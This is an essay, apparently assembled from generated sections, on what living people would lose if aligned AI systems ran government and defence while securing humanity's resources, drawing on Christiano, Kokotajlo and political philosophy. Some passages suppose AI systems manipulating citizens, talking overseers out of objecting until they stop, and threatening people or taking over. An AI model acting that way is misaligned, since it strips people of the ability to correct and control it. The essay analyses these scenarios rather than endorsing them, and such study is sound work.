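# What people alive would lose while AI manages affairs and secures humanity's resources

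## The plan to secure resources first, and the objection to it

Researchers call an AI system *aligned* when it tries to do what the people it serves want. Most research on alignment is about how to build such a system, but some researchers ask what people should do once one exists. One answer is to let aligned AI systems run most affairs for a while. They would earn money, build industry, handle defence and diplomacy, and keep people safe, while humanity puts off deciding what to use the wealth and power for. The *accumulation period* is the time AI systems spend managing most affairs while they secure humanity's resources and safety.

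The objection to the plan is that people who live through that period may lose *self-government*, in which a people makes its own binding common decisions. They may also lose *authorship*, which is shaping one's own life through choices that affect how it goes, and some of their *community*, the relationships and shared activities in which people depend on and answer to one another. A splendid future centuries later would not obviously compensate them for these losses. Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what the plan requires of people, and partly on an old dispute in ethics about whether an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular.

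### Securing influence now and deciding later

The reasoning behind the plan is clearest in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, a 2019 post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Suppose that unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99. Ideally, humans would eventually direct at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources, in expectation, towards things they like. Christiano borrows an argument from Jessica Taylor that they will. If the humans are split into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group gathers influence as effectively as the AI does, then all 100 parties are in the same position. Each should therefore expect 1 per cent of the total, and the human groups together should expect 99 per cent.

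The plan depends on that "if", which Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of humans with similar resources has a matching strategy that wins them about as much *flexible influence*. The name comes from game theory and doesn't mean that anyone has to copy anything. An aligned AI searches for ways to gain influence much as an unaligned AI would, and the influence it gains goes to its human principals.

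Flexible influence means resources and power whose use people can decide later. An AI that wants only to make paperclips, the stock example of an alien goal, already knows how it would use any resources it gained. Humans don't yet know what they want in the long run, and working that out first would delay them in gathering resources. Money, energy, computing hardware and military security are useful for nearly any purpose, so people can gather them first. An aligned AI doesn't even need a good model of its user's deepest values to help. In the comments under the post, Christiano says that an AI that understood nothing about its user could still look for strategies that serve a wide variety of long-term goals, and consult the user once it was in a good position.

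Delay also seems to matter little on the time scale he has in mind. Human decisions might speed up or slow down the settlement of space by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. So avoiding a loss of influence is urgent, but there is hardly any hurry to decide how to use that influence. Some writers set aside a whole era for that decision, which they call the "long reflection".

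Christiano wrote the post to supply a premise for arguments about alignment, not to propose a plan for society, and he doesn't describe how people would live in the meantime. He thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions within 60 years. Other details have to be inferred from his remarks about what could go wrong.

In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it, and the things valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard supplies the labour, the parents' care directs it, and the children are what the parents value. In the accumulation period, AI systems supply the labour, and humans supply the values and receive the benefits. Carlsmith is confident that biological human labour will be wildly uncompetitive in the long run, but he thinks human values might stay competitive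 if AI systems work on their behalf. He also calls this vision of the future alien and open to question in many ways.

The separation works well for guarding children, since they are just as safe whoever guards them. It works less well when the good consists in doing the labour, as with governing or working out how to live. A town that hires a perfect administrator to settle all its disputes gets them settled, but its citizens have not governed themselves. This is a loss only if self-government has value beyond the decisions it produces, as the objection assumes.

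### Why competition favours AI management

People might answer that they will use AI for defence and industry and keep the rest of life in their own hands. But living uses resources, and a rival may not have to spend any on it. In the last of the eleven possible failures Christiano lists, the unaligned AI spends everything it has on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of what they have on this and the rest on other things they care about. He says it would then be unsurprising if the AI ended up with 10 per cent of the influence instead of 1 per cent.

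The arithmetic is simple if every unit of investment earns the same return. Let *a* be the AI's starting share and *f* the fraction of their resources that humans invest. The AI's eventual share is

a / (a + (1 − a) × f).

With *a* = 0.01 and *f* = 0.1, this gives the AI a final share of about 9.2 per cent, close to Christiano's round figure. If humans invest half, the AI ends with about 2 per cent. The share humans lose by living well is therefore small at first, but it grows quickly as they consume more of what they have.

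Deliberation, like consumption, can slow the securing of resources. It takes time, and people who insist on understanding a plan before they approve it will reject or delay some plans that would have worked. Wei Dai, who wrote the most persistent criticisms under the post, compares the situation to a game of chess against a superhuman AI. A human player may see that the opponent is taking the better positions and still be unable to stop it. The only remedy is to let an AI of one's own make all the moves and play to win, regardless of any preferences one had about *how* to win. That is a small sacrifice in a chess game, but applying the same logic to a country's economy and defence would leave people as spectators while AI accumulates resources for them.

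Carlsmith distinguishes two situations that create this pressure and call for different remedies. In an arms race, every party would prefer that all of them spent less, so an enforceable agreement leaves everybody better off. Two states are in that position if both want to keep people in charge but each fears the other will not. A rival with different values is harder to deal with. Carlsmith imagines "locusts", value systems that want only to grow and consume as fast as possible and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Locusts give up nothing they care about by racing, so they have no reason to agree to stop. Carlsmith also lists more ordinary disadvantages that good agents may face. They may refuse to lie or steal, have frail biological humans to protect, and stop to reflect where a rival goes ahead.

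He answers that the best futures probably require somebody to prevent or constrain such competitors. This frightens him, because controls strong enough to do it could turn totalitarian or stop a society from changing. The objection therefore applies even if the race is prevented, since people could lose self-government to whatever authority prevents it, rather than by delegating everything to keep up.

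Still, nobody has shown that the pressure is overwhelming. One reader of Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at perhaps 80 per cent, and so the expected loss from letting locusts run free at about 20 per cent. Christiano himself notes that a majority needn't copy everything a minority does. It can tax those who save everything for the future, or stop them. Humans who held 99 per cent of resources and could act together would have a good deal of slack, and could use some of it to run their own affairs. Competition requires full AI management only to the extent that humans can't act together, or that their rivals are stronger than in the example.

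### What Christiano doubted, and what he measured

Christiano's fourth, fifth and eleventh points concern the lives of people in the period. The fourth is that humans are fragile, and aligned AI systems may have to keep them alive, both because humans want to live and because someone has to work out what humans want and tell the AI. An AI whose only goal is making paperclips doesn't have to do this, and it can gain an advantage by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems that people rely on. At the extreme, aligned AI systems could put humans in cold storage and revive them when the danger had passed. Christiano thinks this is workable but almost certainly won't become necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy with a world where it was.

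The fifth point is that being open to persuasion is another kind of fragility. If an AI defines its goal as whatever Paul wants, an enemy could subvert the AI by changing Paul's mind instead of killing him. People could protect themselves by talking to one another only in extremely controlled environments. Christiano expects this to be harder to bear than physical isolation from danger, because it cuts people off from one another, and he acknowledges that they may refuse to accept it.

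His eleventh point adds two complications to the arithmetic of spending and saving. First, people care how they acquire resources as well as how much they acquire, so a rival without scruples could pull ahead unless the majority agrees to crush it. Second, humans both store human values and are among the things those values are about, and the two roles may be hard to separate. A plan that needed people only as a store of values could protect them like a document in a vault, but those values include a strong preference against living that way.

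He concludes that these complexities mostly "won't be a big deal quantitatively", because people's short-term preferences are largely compatible with defence and gathering resources, though he is not confident of this. He says the assumption as a whole "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on.

Christiano's judgement is reasonable as an estimate of humanity's share of long-run influence, but that share doesn't measure how well people's lives go in the meantime. Suppose AI systems put every living person in cold storage for a century, kept all of humanity's property safe and then woke everyone up. Humanity's share of influence would be intact, yet nobody would have governed anything, raised a child or met a friend for a hundred years. Those who had been about to do so would have lost a great deal. Whether the extra century at the other end would make up for that is a separate question.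 Christiano considers people's unhappiness as a reason they might refuse a strategy and so lose influence, whereas the objection counts it as a loss in itself.

Wei Dai objected to the same passage for nearly the opposite reason. Christiano had suggested, as a first approximation, looking only at the part of human preferences that concerns the long term. People who care less about the distant future would then have a smaller say in it, and an unaligned AI that cared only about the distant future would gain a one-time advantage. Dai called this "too glib". People who thought carefully might conclude that they ought to care much more about the long term than they do. In that case an AI that defers to their present preferences would be acting on a mistake, and even a one-time advantage for its rivals could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. He saw a basic tension between respecting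 what users want in the short term and succeeding in the long term.

Christiano replied that he shared the worry about people neglecting the long-term future. By a short-term preference, he meant something closer to an instruction to make money and ensure that the user stays in control of it than to an order to start a car company. He also meant the preferences a person would have on reflection. An ordinary user may be unable to tell whether they are still in control, so an AI that served only their present impression of control would serve them badly.

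This helps with Dai's problem but worsens the one raised by the objection. Under Christiano's reading, a person can remain in control in the sense relevant to the AI without noticing any difference from having no control at all. Another commenter, riceissa, made the related point that reflection is meant to change people's minds, so an AI that follows what they would want on reflection will often displease them now. Christiano had said one should not expect users to be unhappy with an arrangement they would endorse on reflection, provided that the AI is well calibrated and understands people well enough. That may be right, but on most understandings, self-government involves people actually making decisions, which is more than an AI correctly predicting that they would have approved.

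### Which handoff the objection needs

A *handoff* is the passing of important decisions from humans to AI systems. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) distinguishes two kinds, because people who argue about handoffs often misunderstand each other. In a *trust-handoff*, people put AI systems in a position where they could successfully betray people, and rely on the systems not to. In a *decision-handoff*, AI systems make the decisions, either officially or in practice. Either kind can be small or large. Someone makes a small trust-handoff if they let a coding assistant write most of a program and could not spot a security hole if the assistant planted one. If they also stop choosing how the program is organised and approve whatever the assistant suggests, they make a small decision-handoff too.

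Kokotajlo illustrates the large version with a child king and his Grand Vizier. The king's word is law, and the Vizier would obey if the king overruled him, but the king never does. Anyone who wants to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour or reform its taxes should therefore study the Vizier. Kokotajlo takes a modern example from *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of rapid AI progress in which a committee of humans formally commands an army of superintelligent systems. Whenever committee members objected in the past, the AI patiently explained why they were wrong and they came to agree, so objecting only wasted time. By the time the AI negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart, they have stopped objecting.

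The objection applies only if there is a large decision-handoff. It applies even if the AI systems are entirely trustworthy, and that case is the most interesting because better engineering cannot answer the objection. A trust-handoff alone does not raise it. Kokotajlo describes a version of *AI 2027* in which, for a substantial period, AI systems could take over but don't, and humans go on arguing and deciding. Those humans run a terrible risk and are arguably at the systems' mercy, but they still govern. He regards decision-handoff without trust-handoff as conceivable but hard to picture, because it would require controls good enough to stop AI systems from seizing power even while they made every important decision.

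Both types are matters of degree, which makes it harder to say when the loss has occurred. At one end, humans cannot stop the AI at all. At the other, opinionated people think hard about each proposal and veto what they dislike, and if they think hard enough, it no longer counts as a handoff. The formal test of who decides would miss a case raised by one commenter on the post, in which a president personally makes every decision but bases it on briefings written by an AI. Kokotajlo's prediction test works better here. If an observer could predict nearly everything that will happen from the AI's views and almost nothing from the citizens' views, the citizens have handed off their decisions, regardless of the constitution.

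Kokotajlo's forecast conflicts with the timing that the objection assumes. He expects powerful actors to trust AI too early but hand over decisions too late, keeping humans "in the loop" long after they mostly slow things down. This would mean people keep a share in government for longer than is efficient. Kokotajlo thinks the delay is harmful, though he is not sure, while someone who makes the objection would see at least part of it as a benefit.

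### Two ways of ranking outcomes

The rest of the argument depends on how to compare losses to people alive now with gains to people who may live later. Philosophers disagree about this, and a family decision illustrates how.

Suppose a couple with two children is deciding whether to have a third. The third child would probably have a good life, but the older two would have less money and less of their parents' time. On a *person-affecting view*, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. The older children's loss therefore counts against having a third. If the couple stops at two, no third child exists to have missed anything, so in the usual version of the view, the happiness that child would have had is no reason to have the child.

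An *impersonal view* ranks outcomes by the total good they contain, no matter who has it or whether those people would otherwise exist. The third child's good life therefore counts too, and if it adds more good than the older two lose, the larger family is the better outcome. The parents may still have a right to decline, because ranking outcomes does not by itself settle what anyone must do. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that handing high-stakes decisions to wise AI systems could benefit at least billions of future digital beings for every human it disenfranchises, and that this benefit outweighs one person's political voice.

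### The argument in premises

The objection can now take a form in which each part is open to separate attack.

1. During the accumulation period, AI systems decide most common affairs.
2. People who live through the period thereby lose much of their self-government, authorship and community.
3. What humanity gains after the period does not repay those people.
4. Benefits to people who might exist do not cancel losses to actual people.

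The modest conclusion is that the plan causes a real loss, which its defenders have to count and justify. The ambitious conclusion is that this loss is enough reason to reject the plan, even if it would produce a magnificent future.

The plan does not strictly entail Premise 1, which is a prediction about institutions. Bentham's Bulldog proposes a compromise in which humans keep full control of the solar system and AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the cosmos. Most people care far more about what happens near home, so both sides could get most of what they want. But during the accumulation period, the competition takes place on Earth, over factories, weapons and public opinion, and a self-governing people would want to decide those affairs themselves. The compromise looks easier to keep once that competition is over.

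How much people would "lose" in premise 2 depends on what would happen otherwise. The loss is large if they would have kept their present powers, but it may be small if the likely alternative is a takeover by unaligned AI or a careless drift into handing control to systems built for profit. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that humans will probably not make most important decisions in the distant future under any arrangement. This weakens the premise less than it seems to, because a loss that is inevitable in a thousand years can still be avoidable for everyone alive now. The premise also groups three goods that may fare differently. A government run by AI could leave friendships alone, or even give people more time for them, while the greatest danger to community is the defensive isolation described in Christiano's fifth point.

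Premise 3 covers only gains that come after the period. It would be false if the people who bore the loss lived to receive those gains, which depends on how long the period lasts and how long they live. Other benefits, such as protection from catastrophe or a cure for a disease that would otherwise have killed some of them, come during the period and go to those same people.

The ethical dispute is over premise 4, but even someone who holds an impersonal view can accept the modest conclusion. If AI management makes the lives of eight billion people worse in some respect, that loss still counts against the total, even if larger gains elsewhere outweigh it. On the impersonal view, though, the loss has no special standing against gains to people not yet born.

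The ambitious conclusion does need premise 4, but the four premises together still don't establish it. They stop a defender of the plan from using the happiness of possible people to cancel the loss, but the defender can still argue that the living gain more than they lose, because they would rather be safe, healthy and governed by machines than free and in danger. Showing that the loss is decisive requires a fifth premise, that what people now alive gain from the plan is worth less to them than what they lose.

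## Self-government, authorship and community as things people can lose

The argument's second premise is that people who live through the accumulation period lose much of their self-government, authorship and community. Suppose AI systems set taxes, teach children and settle lawsuits better than people did, and never betray anyone. The premise then holds only if each of these three goods includes something people can't get from someone else's work, however excellent the results.

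### Self-government and good decisions

Almost by definition, people govern themselves less during the accumulation period. Philosophers disagree about whether debating and deciding common affairs has value in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on democracy distinguishes between evaluating democracy by its outcomes, compared with those of other methods, and evaluating it by qualities of the method, such as its fairness to people who disagree.

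The philosopher Richard Arneson judges forms of government only by their outcomes. According to adambrown.info's notes on his 2004 paper, *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just*, he would choose between democracy and autocracy by "the standard of best results". He grants that democracy seems to produce just decisions more reliably than its rivals, but he considers this contingent and uncertain. The comparison also covers only the rivals people have tried so far, all of which put some humans in charge of others. If an AI administration reliably made more just laws than voters do, Arneson's standard would favour the AI.

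Arneson also denies that people have a basic right to a say in government. He argues that a vote is a small amount of power over other people, since the winners' laws bind the losers too. Nobody has a basic right to direct a stranger's life, and he doesn't see how voting alongside millions of others creates one. He thinks people should hold political power only where their holding it makes things more just.

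Some defenders of democracy reply that people will never know for certain what justice requires, but can still tell a fair way of handling their disagreements from an unfair one. Arneson rejects this argument, and it does have a weakness. Fairness is part of justice, so anyone who doubts that people can know what is just will struggle to explain how they can know what is fair. The argument also doesn't clearly rule out AI management, because a system that weighed every citizen's interests and opinions equally might be a fair way of handling disagreement.

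Colonial rule is a better test of Arneson's view. If an empire governed a distant province with honest courts, moderate taxes and good schools, many people would say that the inhabitants still had a claim to run the province themselves. Anna Stilz's *Decolonization and Self-Determination* (2015) starts from the common conviction that the liberation of the colonies was a moral triumph and asks which theory best explains it. An instrumentalist can point out that the colonial powers governed unjustly, which is true but gives no reason to free the well-run province. Stilz prefers what she calls the associative view, which appeals to people's "maker" interests in taking part in shared political projects that they value. Even an empire that made no mistakes would leave these interests unmet, because other people would be running the projects. In an interview with Stilz about her later book, Sergi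 Morales-Gálvez listed her three conditions for legitimate rule over a territory as rightful occupancy, basic justice and self-determination, so just government isn't enough on its own.

Stilz's view seems to apply directly to AI management, since it makes no difference to a maker interest whether an imperial civil service or a computer has taken over the making. But it is unclear in what sense citizens make their laws now, because in a country of eighty million people one vote almost never changes the outcome. Stilz takes up this challenge in a chapter called *Refining the Political Autonomy Account*. A natural answer is that people can make laws together, just as a violinist helps to make an orchestra's sound even though the audience would hardly notice if she stopped.

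If making is joint, it matters who belongs to the group and what they have to do. The political theorist David Miller argues that theories of this kind struggle to say who "the people" are. If a shared culture defines them, the theory becomes a version of nationalism. If the theory requires people to affirm the regime that governs them, it becomes a form of voluntarism, in which everything depends on their attitude. The second option is a problem under AI management, because citizens could warmly affirm a regime in which they do nothing. If affirming it is enough to make them self-determining, the objection fails wherever AI administration is popular. Otherwise, people have to do some of the governing themselves. The objection should rely on this stricter requirement, because it would be odd to call somebody who only approves a "maker".

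The province may also seem wrong partly because an empire ranks one people above another. Perhaps that ranking is the only thing wrong with a well-run colony. An AI that served everyone equally would not create such a ranking.

### Whether an AI can be anyone's superior

In *The Pecking Order* (2023), Niko Kolodny argues in detail that people have a complaint against being set below another person in power, authority or regard. The state's officials hold enormous power, so a society of equals has to stop them from becoming everyone else's superiors. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews highlights two of his conditions for doing so. "Equal Influence" requires that people subject to the power have an equal opportunity to influence it. "Least Discretion" requires that officials use no more discretion than the reasons for having their office require.

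An AI administration would remove most human officials. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, a reply to three critics, says that only natural individuals can be superior or inferior to one another. He defines freedom from a master as simply not having one, so a solitary hermit has it in full. If an AI governed all citizens alike and answered to none of them in particular, each would be as free of human political masters as the hermit is.

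Sparks and Jayaram (2022), in *Rule by Automation*, reach a similar conclusion about the automated systems that governments already use to issue traffic fines or detect tax fraud. They note that Kolodny approves of "merely equal" procedures, such as a lottery for military service, in which everybody has the same influence because nobody has any. He also writes favourably about inherited laws, because the dead can't be anyone's social superiors. Sparks and Jayaram say the same of machines. An automated system has no moods, doesn't require deference from applicants, and never interprets a rule in bad faith to serve its own ends.

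Kolodny's theory gives little help to someone who objects to AI management. He doubts that being part of a self-governing polity is valuable. He does insist that a policy nobody could plausibly interpret as the people's will is undemocratic, however correct it may be. But on his theory the main thing wrong with undemocratic government is that it sets some people above others, and AI management need not do that. Sharp (2024), in *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy*, questions whether Kolodny has explained why hierarchy is bad in itself, and suggests that egalitarians should be open to ways of containing it other than representative democracy. Sharp's point is general, but an impartial AI administrator is an obvious candidate. Arneson draws the instrumentalist conclusion that anyone who wants a society of equals should choose whichever procedure is most likely to bring one about.

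Kolodny's complaint applies again if some humans control the AI. People who own the systems, write their instructions or can switch them off are superiors with unusually capable systems to carry out their orders. Sparks and Jayaram give the example of a bank whose lending algorithm encodes the bankers' interests. They argue that even a system like this has the advantage of fixed rules, which leave officials less room to decide case by case. But to keep the system from passing on its makers' will, the people's representatives must install it, citizens must be able to contest its decisions, and it must weigh only factors that everyone can accept. These conditions are important during the accumulation period because somebody will presumably have the authority to instruct the AI systems, at least at the start.

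Philip Pettit's theory of freedom is harder to reconcile with AI management. Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone else *could* interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never does. His standard example is the slave of a kind master. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) compares this idea with Kolodny's and distinguishes the "horizontal" question of how a state should protect citizens from one another from the "vertical" question of how it should itself relate to them. A good AI administration might protect citizens from one another better than any police force has, but this would leave open what protects them from the administration.

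Sparks and Jayaram answer that automated systems have no will, and that on Pettit's account only an agent can dominate. That is reasonable for a speed camera, but much less convincing for systems that plan a country's defence, negotiate its treaties and revise their plans when someone gets in the way. In a footnote about blame, they allow that their claims would change for a very advanced AI with something equivalent to a will. If people can sensibly resent such a system, it is hard to see why it couldn't also dominate them.

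Pettit's remedy for domination is control, so the complaint applies to what Kokotajlo calls a trust-handoff. An AI that people could easily overrule would not dominate them, even if they never did overrule it. Domination is therefore a serious objection to some versions of the plan, but it differs from the loss of self-government.

### Rule by systems that people cannot follow

Citizens can use a right to overrule only if they understand what they are overruling. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) is about this problem. By "algocracy" he means a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions, and so structure and limit what people in it can do. He uses the word neutrally and sets aside the scenario in which machines seize power for their own purposes.

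Danaher distinguishes the objection that a system secretly collects data about people, which is a matter of privacy, from the objection that it works in ways human reason can't follow. He thinks this opacity is at least as serious and has had less attention. He applies a classification from the debate on military drones to tax enforcement. With a human *in* the loop, the algorithm picks people to audit only when an official asks. With a human *on* the loop, it runs continuously and issues recommendations or even court summonses, which officials may decline to carry out. With humans *out* of the loop, it does everything. An official on the loop is a weak safeguard if the algorithm weighs more factors than a person can take in, because the official then has no good basis for second-guessing it.

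Danaher models his argument on one that the philosopher David Estlund discusses about *epistocracy*, or rule by those who know best. Its premises are that there are standards, independent of any procedure, for judging whether political decisions are good, that some people are better than others at finding decisions that meet them, and that procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have most of the authority. The conclusion is that authority should go to an elite. Danaher replaces the elite with algorithms to arrive at the threat of algocracy. He thinks legitimacy depends both on outcomes and on whether the people under a procedure can understand it and contribute to it. He is pessimistic because resisting algorithmic systems means giving up real benefits, and he doubts that society can accommodate these systems without sacrificing participation.

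Danaher allows that people can understand and explain the factors behind some data-mining systems, while other systems are too complex for that. An AI that can run a city could presumably explain a good deal in plain language, so better design could remove some of the opacity. The rest is harder to remove. A resident given a clear explanation of why the reservoir should go in the north valley may be unable to tell whether it describes the AI's actual reasoning or is merely persuasive. And if the best decision depends on ten thousand interacting facts, any explanation short enough to follow leaves most of them out. To that extent, opacity comes with any large gap in ability, even if the AI is honest.

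Even if an AI explained its decisions perfectly, they wouldn't be the citizens' own. That point is central to Sean Donahue's *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*. Donahue argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply when the expert is an AI, but that one objection remains: a *people*, as opposed to the individuals in it, would lack adequate opportunity to build up a record of meaningful moral achievement. Suppose one nation abolishes slavery after decades of petitions, boycotts and votes, while in another an AI administrator abolishes it on its own. The law is equally good in both, but only the first nation can be proud of it, because an achievement belongs to whoever did it.

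This seems the best account of what people lose, but it also shows that the loss can matter little in some cases. People who have the opportunity to achieve something can also fail, and their failure often harms others. The nation that took decades to abolish slavery left people enslaved for decades, and it would have been wrong to tell them that their neighbours' moral record was worth the wait. Collective achievement counts for more where mistakes do little harm or mainly harm those who make them. Donahue asks only for *adequate* opportunity, so a people might meet his standard while leaving a good many decisions to machines.

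### Authorship and the machine that gets results

Authorship concerns individuals, and a person can have plenty of it under a government they had no part in choosing. Joseph Raz, in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), describes an autonomous person as part-author of his own life. Authorship is only partial because nobody chooses their parents, their native language or when they are born. For Raz, autonomy requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

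He uses two examples to explain what makes a person's options adequate. A man has fallen into a pit where he has enough food to survive, but he can choose only such things as whether to eat now or later. A woman shares a desert island with a fierce animal that hunts her day and night, so every choice she makes is about staying alive. Neither can shape a life, because one has only trivial choices and the other only desperate ones. People need both large and small choices, with real variety among them.

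By this standard, AI management might well increase authorship. Someone who works two jobs to pay for a parent's medicine is closer to the hunted woman than they would be if an AI administration had abolished poverty and cured the parent. The danger is that life would become more like life in the pit, comfortable but with nothing of consequence left to decide. But people under AI management could still marry or not, have children, join or leave a religion, learn the cello and quarrel with their brothers, so their lives would be far from life in the pit.

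Independence is easier to lose. An administrator that knew each citizen intimately could steer them with well-timed suggestions without forbidding anything. Raz would object to this manipulation because it interferes with how people reach decisions, even if it leaves all their options open. But an AI could run a budget without manipulating anyone, and could give people honest advice when they asked for it.

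Yet if honest advice is always better than a person's own judgement, ignoring it seems foolish, and someone who never ignores it has handed off their own life. Raz's theory of authority supports deference only where getting the right answer is more important than deciding for oneself, which clearly includes the dose of a drug but not the choice of a husband. Within that limit, he says, an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons that apply to them by obeying it than by working things out for themselves. Arneson in effect treats politics as a matter where the right answer is more important, while Stilz thinks deciding for oneself is more important in at least some of it.

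The best-known argument that good results are not enough for a good life is Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). The machine gives its users any experiences they like, so someone floating in its tank could seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse it because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. But when Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and told them nothing about their life outside it, roughly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance to plug in is therefore probably attachment to the life one already has. Still, about half chose to leave a life that felt fine, which is hard to explain if feelings are all that matter.

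AI management is more like Nozick's "result machine" than his experience machine. The result machine produces in the world any result its user would have produced. The user isn't deceived about anything, because a disease the machine cures really is cured, just as people's friends and the money in the town treasury are real under AI management. Nozick still found such machines disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". If an AI runs the village school exactly as the parents would have run it, they get the school they wanted without having run it themselves.

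How much of a person's life this covers depends on which choices the AI takes over. People can still make private choices, such as whom to love or what to believe, almost as freely as before, but an AI that manages the shared world takes over choices such as whether to build on the meadow, what children learn about the last war and how long a burglar stays in prison. The two kinds of choice are not fully separate, because private options depend on shared institutions, as Raz emphasises. Nobody can make a career as a judge, for example, in a country without human courts. A person who would have been a headteacher, a union organiser or a reforming mayor loses the work they would have built their life around, even though no one has interfered in their private affairs.

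Most citizens never reform anything in national politics, and they have so little influence over it that losing that influence would matter little. People can have much more influence in small settings. One vote on a school board of seven often decides the question, and a determined parent can get a road crossing moved. The loss would therefore be very uneven. Many people would lose an option they would never have taken up, some would lose an occasional satisfaction, and a few would lose their life's work.

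Competent management may also weaken people's authorship of their lives, because an AI that is ready to step in lowers the stakes even of choices it never interferes with. If a woman opens a food bank in a town where an AI would have fed everyone by the next morning, her choice makes less difference to anyone than it would have made before. But fire brigades and public hospitals also lower the stakes of people's choices, and hardly anyone feels less the author of their life because of them. The effect becomes worrying only if the AI is a backup for nearly everything people do for each other.

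### Community without need

AI management removes several of the reasons people in a community have to depend on and answer to neighbours who aren't their friends. Community also includes love and friendship, which Kolodny remarks are among the greatest goods of human life and aren't possible without other people, so no administrator could take over a person's part in them.

Need brings together people who would never have chosen each other's company. A farmer and a vet who agree on little still have to work together to deliver a calf, and over twenty years they may come to trust each other. If machines do this kind of work, the remaining ties will rest mostly on affection and shared taste. People tend to choose friends who resemble themselves, so a community held together only by choice may be warmer than the old one but also less varied.

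Answering to one another is a separate tie, which Sparks and Jayaram discuss most carefully. They defend automation but observe that most people would feel deeply uneasy if a machine sentenced them to prison, even if the sentence were just. They try to explain this by *role-reversibility*, the idea that those who judge and those they judge could change places. Actual reversal can't be the whole explanation, since judges are rarely tried themselves. It also isn't enough that the roles might have been reversed, because that would be true in a society that picked its rulers for life by a lottery among infants, which nobody would call a democracy.

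Sparks and Jayaram conclude that automation would remove a mutual vulnerability between officials and the people they judge. A defendant can blame, resent or forgive the judge who evaluates him, and she will feel it. This gives ordinary people some influence over officials and makes the two sides members of one community. People can criticise an automated system, but they can't sensibly resent it. Sparks and Jayaram compare being governed by such systems to a marriage in which both partners have an equal say and can contest every decision but never feel hurt by or grateful to each other. Something essential seems to be missing from that marriage, but they say they don't know whether a society needs the same thing, since it "isn't like a marriage".

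Their account fits well with how maddening it is to deal with a clerk who was only following rules, because there is no one to blame. It also allows answerability to disappear by degrees, depending on how much the AI takes over. If people stopped judging and governing one another but went on teaching, nursing and feeding one another, they would still have many reasons for gratitude and resentment.

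One objection is that work also keeps people apart. Parents miss their children's bedtimes, and friends move hundreds of miles apart for jobs. If AI did the work, they would get that time back. Dependence can also trap people, as it does a wife who can't afford to leave her husband. Relationships that last when nobody needs them may be better evidence of love than those held together by need.

This is a strong reply, though the best-known study of people who suddenly had much more free time is discouraging. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930, leaving most families without work. Despite their extra time, the villagers borrowed about half as many library books as before and took less part in politics. But they were also poor, anxious and ashamed, which people under AI management need not be. Marienthal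 shows that free time alone doesn't produce community, but it gives no reason to think that secure and respected people would waste their time.

Such people could also create needs on purpose. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles, and thought games would be the main occupation in a world where machines met every need. Even though flawless recordings exist, a string quartet can't play without its violist, and the other three will be cross if she doesn't practise. The players really do depend on and answer to one another, but unlike the farmer who depends on the vet, any of them can leave when they stop enjoying it. Philosophy can't settle whether a community can rest entirely on ties of that kind, and no society has tried it.

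### A town after thirty years

All three goods are at stake in an imaginary town of 20,000 people. Thirty years ago its residents voted to let an AI system run the schools, the budget and the courts. The system serves them all equally, and no outside company controls it. Every child has a patient tutor and leaves school reading well. The roads are in good repair, and taxes have fallen. The courts settle most disputes within a week and give written reasons, and a losing party can appeal to a separate system. The council still meets and may overrule any decision, but it last did so in the sixth year, when it tried to keep a failing bus route open. Two years later it admitted that the AI had been right.

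| | What residents still have | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | Well-taught children, and a free choice of what to teach them at home | Any part in deciding what the town's children should learn, and careers as teachers or heads |
| Budget | Good services, low taxes, a council with a veto | The experience of arguing for a plan, losing, and living with the neighbours' choice |
| Courts | Quick and consistent justice, with reasons and an appeal | Juries, and a judge who can feel a defendant's resentment |
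| Private life | Marriage, faith, friendship, hobbies, more free time | Very little, unless they wanted a public career |
| The town as a whole | Safety, and a history of sound decisions | Decisions they can call their own achievement, and people who know how to run the place |

Nobody under 48 has lived as an adult under the old arrangement, and few residents of any age could now draw up a budget or try a case. This weakens the council's veto, because its members know they can reject a proposal but lack the skill to write an alternative. People who freely delegated the work may find after three decades that they have no practical way to take it back.

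Arneson would find little to regret here, except perhaps that fragility. Kolodny would see no human superior in the town, and so no complaint of the kind he cares about. The town serves Stilz's maker interests less well. The founding vote was an act of self-determination, but a resident who was ten at the time had no part in it and has helped to make very little since. Donahue could add that the town has achieved nothing together since the first of its thirty good years.

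A heavier-handed AI might assign school leavers to careers, hide its reasons, nudge people towards opinions it finds convenient and ban amateur theatre to save electricity. It might even restrict contact with outsiders to protect residents from hostile persuasion, as Christiano feared. Residents would lose independence, many private options and much of their community. These losses don't come from running schools, budgets or courts well, and a different AI could do the same work without causing them. The same is true of being subject to whoever secretly controls the system.

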